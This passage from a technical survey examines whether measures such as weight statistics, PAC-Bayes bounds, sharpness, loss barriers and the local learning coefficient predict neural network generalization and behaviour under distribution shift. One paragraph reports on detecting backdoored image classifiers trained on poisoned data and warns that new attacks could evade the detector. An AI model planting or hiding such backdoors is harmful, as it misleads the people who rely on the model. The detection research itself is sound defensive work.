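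They tested it on ResNet-18s, on vision transformers with about 21 million weights, and on vision transformers with architectures the predictor wasn't trained on. They also predicted the error on corrupted images, which is a same-label shift. The table gives the best tau of any version of their method and the tau of a predictor that uses only simple weight statistics.

| Target | Networks | Graph method | Simple statistics |
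|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Test accuracy | Vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Test accuracy | Vision transformers, new architectures | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Error on corrupted images | ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Error on corrupted images | Vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.90 |

This predictor transfers better than the one from Unterthiner and colleagues, though only between members of one family. The results for corrupted images show that weights contain information about performance under distribution shift. But training the predictor required first choosing the corruptions and measuring the error of thousands of networks on them. Ordinary test accuracy might rank the networks by corruption error just as well.

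Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report a more distinctive result on backdoors. An attacker who plants altered examples in the training data can make a network misclassify any image that contains a secret trigger, and an ordinary test set won't reveal this. For each of three known attacks, one version of the graph method separated tampered ResNet-18s from clean ones almost perfectly, and simple statistics did nearly as well. However, the detector was trained on examples of the same attacks, and the researchers warn that an attacker could design a new one to evade it.

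A purpose-built collection of networks may now be less necessary. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) describes a weight-reading model trained on whatever networks were available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and reports that it works for kinds of data absent from its training.

### PAC-Bayes measures

PAC-Bayes measures combine the size of the weights with how precisely they need to be set. The theory replaces the trained network with a cloud of networks, obtained by adding random noise of standard deviation σ to each weight in the vector *w*. It compares this cloud with one of the same width that was fixed before training, here centred on zero. The divergence between the two clouds is ‖*w*‖²/2σ², and it enters the bound on the error with a further factor of one half. Zhang and Louis use this version:

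$$C=\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2/4\sigma^2+\ln(n/\delta)+10}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. Researchers usually make σ as large as they can before the network's training accuracy drops, so this measure needs training data. For example, if the length of *w* is 20, σ is 0.1 and *n* is 50,000, the first term under the root is 10,000 and *C* is about 0.45. For a network that tolerates only half as much noise, *C* is about 0.9. Both the path norm and a PAC-Bayes measure were among the better performers in the large studies, so they are good candidates for a harder test.

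### The fragility audit

Zhang and Louis test whether a measure stays constant when the network's performance does. They trained ResNet-50s on Fashion-MNIST with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images, and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate. The optimizers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which bases each step on a running average of the loss's slopes, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight.

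With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and both fell and rose. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million, then fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error was nearly the same in all three settings, even though the path norms of two networks could differ by a factor of a million.

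The path norm also keeps changing after the networks fit the training data. Under SGD, the networks reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the path norm then declined slowly from about 500. Under Adam at the same learning rate, they reached 100% at about epoch 114, and the path norm, which had started near 0.01, kept climbing and reached about 1. This is probably because larger weights make the scores more extreme, which can lower the training loss even after every answer is right. Distances from initialization also kept growing under Adam, while a measure based on margins stabilized under both optimizers.

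Wrong labels make a dataset harder, so a good measure should rise as the share of wrong labels grows. When Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels and trained with SGD, the path norm rose at a learning rate of 0.1 but fell at 0.001.

The PAC-Bayes measure is steadier, but it barely distinguished three datasets of different difficulty. Zhang and Louis trained the same architecture with the same settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are increasingly difficult. The test errors clearly differed, as did the rate at which they fell with more data, but the PAC-Bayes curves almost coincided. The measure also depended far more on the choice of optimizer than on the quality of the labels. In the experiment with wrong labels, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam but stayed at 12 to 13 under SGD.

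To compare measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on two datasets with many settings and seeds. For pairs of networks whose test errors were within 1 point of each other, they calculated the factor by which each measure typically differed.

| Measure | Typical factor between equally accurate networks |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, with noise in proportion to each weight | 1.1 |
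| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, as defined above | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization (Frobenius) | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10<sup>28</sup> |

The typical factor for the path norm is far smaller than the swings on Fashion-MNIST, which are an extreme case. The number of weights gets a perfect score for stability even though it predicts generalization poorly, so stability alone is weak evidence that a measure predicts generalization.

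One objection is that the choice of optimizer changes what a network learns, so a measure should change with it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed with their fifty copies of ResNet-50 that networks with equal test error can still have learned different things. A swing in the path norm could in principle reflect such a difference, but the audit uses only in-distribution error, so it would count the swing as a fault.

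Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which cancel any change in the overall scale of the weights before them. For networks that are entirely insensitive to this scale, Zhang and Louis prove that a suitable schedule of growing learning rates increases the norm of the weights at every step without changing the function that training produces. In an experiment with this schedule, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error stayed flat. Because the schedule does not change the function, a hidden difference in behaviour cannot explain the rise.

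### Measuring functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis favour a bound that never looks at the trained weights. Let *P* be the probability that a network with random weights would label every training example correctly. For two-class problems, the error ε of a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data satisfies, with high probability,

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)<\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1}$$

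where δ and γ are small permitted probabilities of failure. If *n* is 10,000 and *P* is e<sup>−2000</sup>, the right-hand side is about 0.2 and the error is below roughly 18%. Random networks are more likely to produce the labels of an easy dataset than those of a hard one, so the bound should be lower for easy data. In the audit it ranked two-class versions of the three datasets correctly and rose smoothly with the share of wrong labels.

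The bound also passed a test with shuffled pixels. Applying one fixed shuffle to all MNIST images makes no difference to a fully connected network, and the bound stayed at 0.142. When the researchers shuffled training and test images independently, which destroys the useful information, test error rose to about 50% and the bound to 0.532. The path norm then ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimizer and when training stopped.

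Nobody can compute *P* exactly for a large network, so Zhang and Louis estimate it with a Gaussian process, which models an infinitely wide version of the network. In this model, the features the network extracts from an image are fixed from the start. Real networks learn their features during training. The bound doesn't account for this learning, which on some datasets strongly affects how quickly networks improve with more data.

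It also depends only on the architecture and the training data, so all fifty copies of ResNet-50 would get the same value.

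## Sharpness and loss barriers around the trained weights

A measurement that separates fifty copies of one network has to depend on each copy's final weights. Sharpness does, because it describes how fast the training loss rises when those weights change slightly. A version of it was the best measure in the 2019 study by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, although that study covered only small networks and in-distribution data. Loss barriers, a more recent idea, compare two trained networks using the loss of the networks between them in weight space.

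### Computing sharpness for two weights

The smallest useful example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight *u* and then by a weight *v*. Suppose it should return its input unchanged, and that the only training input is 1. The squared error is

$$L(u,v)=(uv-1)^2$$

which is zero wherever *uv* = 1, for example at the point (1, 1).

Average-case sharpness is the average rise in loss when random noise is added to every weight. At (1, 1), it is about 0.020 for noise with standard deviation 0.1. Worst-case sharpness is the rise in loss caused by the most damaging weight change within a fixed distance. For a distance of 0.1, that change raises each weight by about 0.07 and the loss by 0.021.

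The curvature form uses the Hessian, which is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Wherever *uv* = 1, it is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2v^2 & 2\\ 2 & 2u^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature of the surface along its main directions. At (1, 1) they are 4 and 0. The loss is flat where *u* grows as *v* shrinks, because their product hardly changes. For small changes, the Hessian predicts both other measures. Average-case sharpness is half the noise variance times the sum of the eigenvalues, or 0.005 × 4 = 0.02. Worst-case sharpness is half the squared distance times the largest eigenvalue, which is also 0.02 here because the other eigenvalue is zero.

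The worst-case formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that, away from a minimum, the formula with a small radius mostly measures the slope of the loss surface. This matters for large networks because developers often stop training them well before the loss reaches zero.

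### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima generalize better. The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data. If the trained weights lie in a narrow valley, a small shift of the surface can raise their loss considerably, but in a broad valley the loss stays low. According to Zhang and Louis, interest in the idea revived when Keskar and colleagues observed that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test error.

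In 2017, Dinh and colleagues showed that the same rescaling that inflates weight norms can make a network that generalizes well arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs. In the two-weight network, multiplying *u* by ten and dividing *v* by ten moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), where the loss surface is much steeper.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case, noise of 0.1 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
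| Worst-case, distance of 0.1 | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 4 | 200 |
| Average-case adaptive, noise of 10% of each weight | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Adaptive sharpness, in the last row, is the usual reply to the objection. Kwon and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and it changes each weight in proportion to its size. If *u* grows by 10% and *v* by 5%, the product grows by 15.5% whatever the two weights were, so the rescaling has no effect. Keskar and colleagues had earlier let each weight change in proportion to its size plus one, which reduces the effect of rescaling but doesn't remove it.

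The objection proves that sharpness alone can't cause poor generalization. Sharpness could still predict generalization in practice, since ordinary training may rarely produce such lopsided weights.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the network's outputs. If a network already classifies all its training data correctly, enlarging its final weights shrinks both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. One remedy is to divide the outputs for each input by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

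### Adaptive sharpness and ordinary test error

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on much larger networks than earlier studies used. They compared only networks with the same architecture, because a different architecture has a different loss surface. Their test was therefore easier than those in the 2019 and 2020 studies, which also compared networks of different depths and widths.

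One of their groups was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Another group had first been trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset. A third was 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, almost all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different hyperparameters. The language group was 50 copies of BERT that differed only in random seed. The researchers also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with at most 1% training error.

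The table gives Kendall's tau between worst-case adaptive sharpness and error. A positive value means flatter networks tended to make fewer errors, as the theory predicts. Each weight could change by at most 0.05% to 0.2% of its size, depending on the group. "Rescaled" means the scores were divided by their standard deviation.

| Networks | Ordinary test, rescaled | Ordinary test, raw | Shifted tests, rescaled | Shifted tests, raw |
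|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from scratch | 0.08 | −0.42 | −0.07 to 0.09 | −0.45 to −0.27 |
| ImageNet, after ImageNet-21k | −0.48 | −0.10 | −0.51 to −0.33 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| ImageNet, from CLIP | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.47 to −0.28 | −0.58 to −0.18 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.21 to −0.09 | −0.24 to −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | −0.20 | −0.68 | −0.23 | −0.63 |

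On ordinary test data, the best result is 0.30, or 65% of pairs in the right order, but this varied across networks. Sharpness ranked test error well among ResNets that used the same data augmentation, but not between groups that used different augmentation. For the small vision transformers, it failed even within groups that used the same augmentation, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

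The one clear success was average-case sharpness with rescaled scores, which had a tau of 0.42 to 0.46 for the 56 transformers trained from scratch. The same measure had a tau of −0.25 to −0.11 for the transformers that had first trained on ImageNet-21k. Someone who validated the measure on the first group and then used it to rank the second would have done slightly worse than chance.

A toy model suggests why no single version of sharpness works everywhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the two-weight network to many inputs, each with its own pair of weights, so that each product *uv* is the coefficient of one input. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. If the coefficients (3, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both fit the training data, the first set is flatter by average-case sharpness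 (3 against 4.5) and the second is flatter by worst-case sharpness (1.5 against 3). The first solution is the better guess if only a few inputs matter, and the second if they all do, so the right measure depends on the data. Even with the right measure, tau was only about 0.8 in an experiment with 200 such models.

### Sharpness and shifted data

Most of the correlations for shifted tests in the table are negative, although the flat-minima argument seems to apply even more strongly to shifted data, which should move the loss surface further. These tests use four ImageNet variants, which contain artistic renderings, sketches, unusually difficult photographs and objects in unusual positions.

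The reversal is most consistent for the models fine-tuned from CLIP. One version of the measure reached a tau of −0.67 on the difficult photographs, which means it put more than 80% of pairs in the wrong order. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. Higher rates tend to produce flatter solutions, and they often improve generalization when a network trains from scratch. In fine-tuning, however, they overwrite the features that help the model handle sketches and renderings, which CLIP learned from a far larger dataset. In both cases, sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate, which the developer already knows.

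The copies of BERT are a cleaner test because they share every hyperparameter. Their accuracy on ordinary data is nearly the same, but on one part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat common shortcuts, it ranges from 5% to 55%. The worst-case measures in the table are barely correlated with this difference, and where they are, the sharper copies did slightly better. An average-case version had a correlation of −0.58 on the same part of HANS, so sharper copies again tended to do better, contrary to the theory.

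Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, had already found that sharpness was of little use for predicting error under distribution shift. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on datasets that combine several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or digits rotated by different angles. They left some sources out of training and tried to predict each classifier's error on them. For each dataset and choice of training sources, they drew 100 random hyperparameter settings.

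The table gives rank correlations with error on the unseen source, averaged over these conditions. For the last column, the researchers combined the measure with the error on held-out data from the training sources, using one formula fitted for all conditions.

| Measure | Alone | With held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error on the training sources | 0.712 | |
| Uncertainty of the network's answers on the new source | 0.734 | 0.777 |
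| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 |
| Sensitivity of the outputs to the input pixels | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Path norm | 0.39 | 0.699 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 |

Sharpness alone predicted little, and adding it to the held-out error did not improve the prediction. Fitting a separate formula for each condition raised the combined correlation only to 0.713.

Fisher alignment did better alone. The Fisher information, which is related to the Hessian, describes how sensitive a network's outputs are to each direction in weight space. It doesn't require labels, so Vedantam and colleagues could compute it on images from the new source and check whether the sensitive directions matched those for the training images. Fisher alignment's correlation was positive on all three datasets, from 0.21 to 0.59. The drop to 0.092 in the combined formula probably reflects a difference in scale between datasets,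 because the combination reached 0.727 with separate formulas. That is only a small gain over held-out error, and measuring alignment requires images from where the network will be used.

### Loss barriers

A loss barrier requires two trained networks with the same architecture. Call their weights θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>. Mixing them in different proportions gives a straight line of new networks, and one records the loss of each. The height of the barrier is the largest amount by which that loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two original losses:

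$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

If the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the networks linearly connected.

In the two-weight example, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss. At their midpoint, (0, 0), the network always outputs 0 and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. The networks at both endpoints return every input unchanged, so a barrier can separate two weight settings that compute the same function.

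Larger networks have a similar problem, because reordering the neurons in a layer rearranges the weights without changing the outputs. *BUMP* (2026) describes the standard remedy of reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before mixing the weights. Ainsworth and colleagues found that this could remove the barrier entirely. A barrier therefore suggests a real difference between the networks only if it remains after reordering.

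### Barriers between language models with different strategies

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 copies of BERT, including the 50 that Andriushchenko and colleagues later used. Each copy was trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. A network can often get the answer right by checking whether the two sentences share the same words. The HANS dataset includes pairs where this fails, such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge", where the first doesn't imply the second.

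For each pair of copies, the researchers mixed the weights in steps of one tenth and measured the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI examples. They then looked for the highest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap. Suppose that the loss along the line is 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0. The ordinary barrier is zero, because the loss never rises above that of the endpoints, but there is a hill of 0.3 in the middle, and the convexity gap detects it. (*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports similar hills between image classifiers and also measures them from the low points on either side.)

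Grouping the copies by their convexity gaps gave two clusters. The 12 copies in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy on the HANS pairs with shared words, and the rest averaged 30.1%. On MNLI, the two clusters' accuracies were 83.9% and 84.4%. The clusters predicted the HANS results far better than sharpness did. Convexity gaps computed from the training data alone also tracked those results closely, so finding the clusters doesn't require shifted data. Juneja and colleagues also aligned the copies' neurons, but the best match they found left every neuron in place, so differences in neuron order probably don't explain the barriers.

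This is some of the best evidence that geometry near the trained weights can reveal differences that an ordinary test barely detects, but there are several reasons for caution.

The clusters also differed on the ordinary test, where the gap of half a percentage point on MNLI is 2.5 times the standard deviation within either cluster. In a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, ordinary accuracy matched the clusters better than accuracy on the shifted test did. Plain distance between the copies' weights also produced strong clusters, so measuring the barriers may be unnecessary.

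Even the better cluster does not do well on these pairs, where guessing would get 50%. On another part of HANS, where the shortcut involves grammatical phrases instead of shared words, the copies that did best tended to belong to the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses syntax, including the shortcuts that syntax permits, while the smaller one treats a sentence more like an unordered set of words. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, barriers separated one copy from the other 47, and that copy did best on unfamiliar sentences. A barrier can therefore indicate that two models differ without showing which one will fail.

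The clusters may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer. Its barriers were similar in size, but it had no clear clusters, and it did much better on the pairs with shared words.

### Barriers and shortcut features

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 images and let its position reveal the class. A network trained on these images learns to use the box as a shortcut, while one trained on the originals has to recognize the objects. They found a loss barrier on the straight line between the two networks' weights, even after reordering neurons, but could still connect the networks by a simple curve along which the loss stayed low.

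They conjecture that if two networks can't be linearly connected after accounting for such symmetries, they must rely on different features of the input. They support this with a proof for a simplified model and experiments on several datasets and architectures. Two networks with no barrier between them can still rely on different features. In linear regression, for instance, the loss stays at zero along the line between any two exact solutions, even if they use different inputs.

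Developers who discover a shortcut often try to remove it by fine-tuning on clean data. Lubana and colleagues did this with 2,500 images without boxes and found that, at small or medium learning rates, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its original weights and kept using the box. They also tried a method that creates a loss barrier between the old and new weights while making the network's representations similar with and without the box. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18s originally trained on data in which 60% of the images had boxes.

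| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Informative box on a random picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The network that still depends on the box would score slightly higher on a clean test set, but it follows the box when the box and the picture disagree. A developer who had fine-tuned a model to remove a known shortcut could check for a barrier. Finding none would be a warning sign, because it would suggest that little had changed. The experiment does not show how often this check would be right for natural shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with an object.

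### What the comparison requires

A loss barrier is measured between two networks, so a forecaster needs reference models with the same architecture. In the language experiments, all the copies also started from the same pretrained weights. If two networks were trained from different random weights, the forecaster would first need to match their neurons, and a poor match could leave a meaningless barrier.

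A developer also needs to know how the reference models behave. The clusters of BERT models emerged from ordinary data, but it took testing on HANS to show how each cluster behaved. To place a new model, a developer would need at least one reference that handles the relevant shift well and one that handles it badly, and identifying them would require labelled examples of that shift. The developer could then sort later models using ordinary data alone.

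Computation is a smaller obstacle at this scale. Comparing all pairs of 100 copies took Juneja and colleagues 114 GPU-hours, and comparing one new model with a few references would take a small fraction of that. A company that buys access to a model without its weights can't make the comparison.

### Recent results on shifted data and large models

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a new entropy-based measure of sharpness ranks generalization gaps better than other sharpness measures. However, the reported correlations use whichever value of the measure's adjustable parameter gave the highest correlation, and a forecaster couldn't know that value beforehand. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* finds that suitable pairs of sharpness and complexity measures explain generalization well in a range of settings, but that success depends heavily on how far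 one perturbs the weights, and some failures remain.

The evidence on shifted data is still mixed. In *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), sharpness rises when detectors of synthetic speech meet unfamiliar recordings, and its link with generalization is strongest where the mismatch is large. If sharpness rises only on the unfamiliar recordings, though, it can't predict failure before the detector meets them, and computing the loss on them requires labels. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, find that regularization, such as weight decay or data augmentation, often produces sharper minima, and that these can coincide with better robustness and calibration. They also show that a tighter decision boundary can increase sharpness in a network that generalizes perfectly, so rejecting networks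 above a sharpness threshold would exclude some of the best ones.

Much of the recent interest is in training for flatness. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports better accuracy on shifted graph data, and *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies the approach to language models that learn reasoning from automatically checked answers. Such methods can work even if sharpness is a poor predictor of generalization. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* identifies small networks for which some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, yet training for flatness still finds ones that generalize well. Something besides flatness must therefore explain why the training succeeds on these networks.

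There is little direct evidence on whether sharpness predicts generalization failures in large language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely examined the link between sharpness and generalization for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices. *TuneAhead* (2026) does make predictions, but of the result of fine-tuning rather than of failure on unfamiliar data. It uses a short trial run, with average-case sharpness as one of its inputs, and avoids estimates based on the Hessian because they are unstable and require too much computation for models of this size. When sharpness in the trial run was low, forecasts tended to be more accurate and loss curves smoother.

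Any such test on language models would also need more than one kind of shift. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi et al., 2025) measured how OLMo2 and OPT performed on several shifted test sets during fine-tuning. After controlling for performance on unshifted data, it found that performance on one shifted set could be positively or negatively correlated with performance on another, depending on the model.

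## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, unlike sharpness, measures how fast the region of low loss around the trained weights shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which different weights can produce the same outputs. A theorem connects a coefficient of this kind to generalization error, but it doesn't cover the kind of training that developers use.

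### Volume and exponent

Start from weights *w*\* at a minimum of the loss and draw a small ball around them. Choose a tolerance ε, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at *w*\*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient as the exponent λ in

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

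for small ε. Here *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. When *m* is 1, the logarithm disappears.

If a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is *w*², the loss is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε<sup>1/2</sup>, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε<sup>1/4</sup>, so λ is 1/4.

For the bowl-shaped loss *a*² + *b*², where *a* and *b* are the weights, the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, contrasts regular minima like this one with the loss *a*²*b*², which is zero along both axes. When both weights range from −1 to 1, the low-loss region of *a*²*b*² is a cross along the axes with area 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2.

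| Loss | λ | Volume for ε = 0.01 | Volume for ε = 0.0001 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10 |
| *w*⁴ | 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| *a*² + *b*² | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 100 |
| *a*²*b*² | 1/2, with a logarithm | 1.32 | 0.22 | 5.9 |

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to describe the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error. A regular minimum with *d* weights has a λ of *d*/2. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because many changes to their weights make no difference. Researchers treat a lower coefficient as a sign of a simpler solution.

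### What second derivatives leave out

The Hessian is zero at the minimum of *w*⁴, at the minimum of *w*⁶ (where λ is 1/6), at the origin for *a*²*b*², and everywhere on a completely flat loss. Sharpness measures based on the Hessian can't distinguish these cases, but the coefficient can.

The coefficient also doesn't measure the scale of the curvature, which the Hessian does. The losses *w*² and 100*w*² both have a λ of 1/2, although their second derivatives are 2 and 200. For a tolerance of 0.01, the low-loss interval is ten times as long for *w*² as for 100*w*². At any tolerance that matters in practice, the constant *c* can be as important as the exponent.

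The local learning coefficient, λ, does not change under the rescaling that makes sharpness unreliable. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. For example, the two-weight network with loss (*uv* − 1)² has a λ of 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

### From the coefficient to generalization error

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, which doesn't settle on one set of weights. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and multiplies the probability of each setting by how well it predicts the training data. The result is the posterior. To make a prediction, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. For *n* training examples, the expected generalization error is then

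$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\frac{\lambda}{n}+o\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

Here λ is the learning coefficient of the whole model, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes as the lowest of its local coefficients. The error *G*<sub>n</sub> is the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, not the share of wrong answers. For a regular model with 1,000 weights trained on 10,000 examples, λ is 500 and the expected error is about 0.05. A singular model of the same size, trained on as many examples but with a λ of 100, would have an expected error of about 0.01.

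Levine lists the assumptions. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, and some setting of the weights reproduces that distribution exactly. The divergence is an analytic function of the weights, which means a power series describes it near every point. The prior is positive everywhere, and the log-likelihood ratio doesn't vary too much near the best weights.

Two limits matter more here than these technical conditions. Developers train with gradient descent, which stops at a single setting of the weights. Researchers don't yet know whether gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior. The theorem also assumes that the test data come from the training distribution, so it does not estimate the error on blurred photographs or another hospital's slides.

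Among solutions that fit the data equally well, the posterior gives increasing weight to those with the smallest λ as the amount of data grows. Levine points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that such a solution is the intended one. It could be a shortcut that gives the right answers on the training distribution and fails elsewhere.

The theorem covers the whole model's coefficient, but in practice researchers estimate the local coefficient of one trained network. Muta and Imaizumi write in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (November 2026) that the link between the local coefficient and generalization had so far been only empirical. One of the two inequalities they prove is that, at any local minimum of the true error (the expected loss on the whole distribution, not just the training set), the number of directions with non-zero curvature is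 at most 2λ. The two are equal for the two-weight network, which has one curved direction and a λ of 1/2.

Their other inequality limits how many noticeably different loss functions exist close to the best weights. The covering number *N* is the number of functions needed so that every function in that neighbourhood is within a distance τ of one of them. For τ above some constant ρ,

$$N\le\left(1+\frac{C}{\tau-\rho}\right)^{2\lambda}$$

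If *C*/(τ − ρ) is 9, a λ of 1 allows at most 100 such functions and a λ of 2 allows at most 10,000. The number of weights doesn't appear in the exponent, and a smaller covering number gives a tighter limit on the generalization gap. This supports using the coefficient outside Bayesian learning, but only for weights near a global minimum of the true error and for in-distribution data. Because the result is only an upper bound, a network with a high coefficient may still generalize well.

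### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling instead:

1. Start at the trained weights *w*\* and record the training loss there.
2. Take a gradient step on a small batch of training data, add random noise to every weight, and pull the weights slightly back towards *w*\*. Repeat this thousands of times.
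3. Discard the early steps, while the weights are still spreading out, and average the training loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at *w*\* and multiply by *n*β.

The estimate is therefore

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_n(w_t)-L_n(w^*)\right]$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the gradient counts against the noise. The theory recommends β = 1/ln *n*. For 50,000 examples, *n*β is then about 4,620, and an average excess loss of 0.1 gives an estimate of 462.

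The one-weight examples show why this works. With a weak pull towards *w*\*, the sampler visits each value of the weight with probability proportional to e<sup>−*n*β*L*</sup>. For the loss *w*², the average loss under this distribution is 1/(2*n*β), and multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2. For *w*⁴, the average is 1/(4*n*β), which gives 1/4.

Average-case sharpness is similar but uses noise of a fixed size, while here the weights drift further in directions where the loss stays low.

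### Calibration, cost and failures

Checking an estimate requires a network whose true coefficient is known, and there are few of these. The largest are deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. Lau and colleagues' estimates agreed closely with the theoretical values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. For networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper limits that can help to interpret an estimate.

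The true coefficient of a network like ResNet-18 is unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks that are alike in most respects. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate, batch size or momentum, one at a time. Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks had reached zero training loss. This is encouraging, but the same prediction could have been made from the learning rate alone. Varying several hyperparameters at once, as the large studies of generalization measures did, would show whether the coefficient improves on predictions made from the hyperparameters.

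Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight sampler runs of 4,000 steps each and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run. Tracking the coefficient throughout the training of one small transformer took about an hour on a TPU, a specialized chip.

Choosing the sampler's settings is harder than getting enough compute. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested many combinations of settings and plotted the running estimate to catch failures. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes. A run can also stop before the estimate has settled, or the weights can leave the neighbourhood. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*,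 saw the sampler move to a different solution with a lower loss. They chose a step size by hand for each group of solutions, and smaller steps required longer runs.

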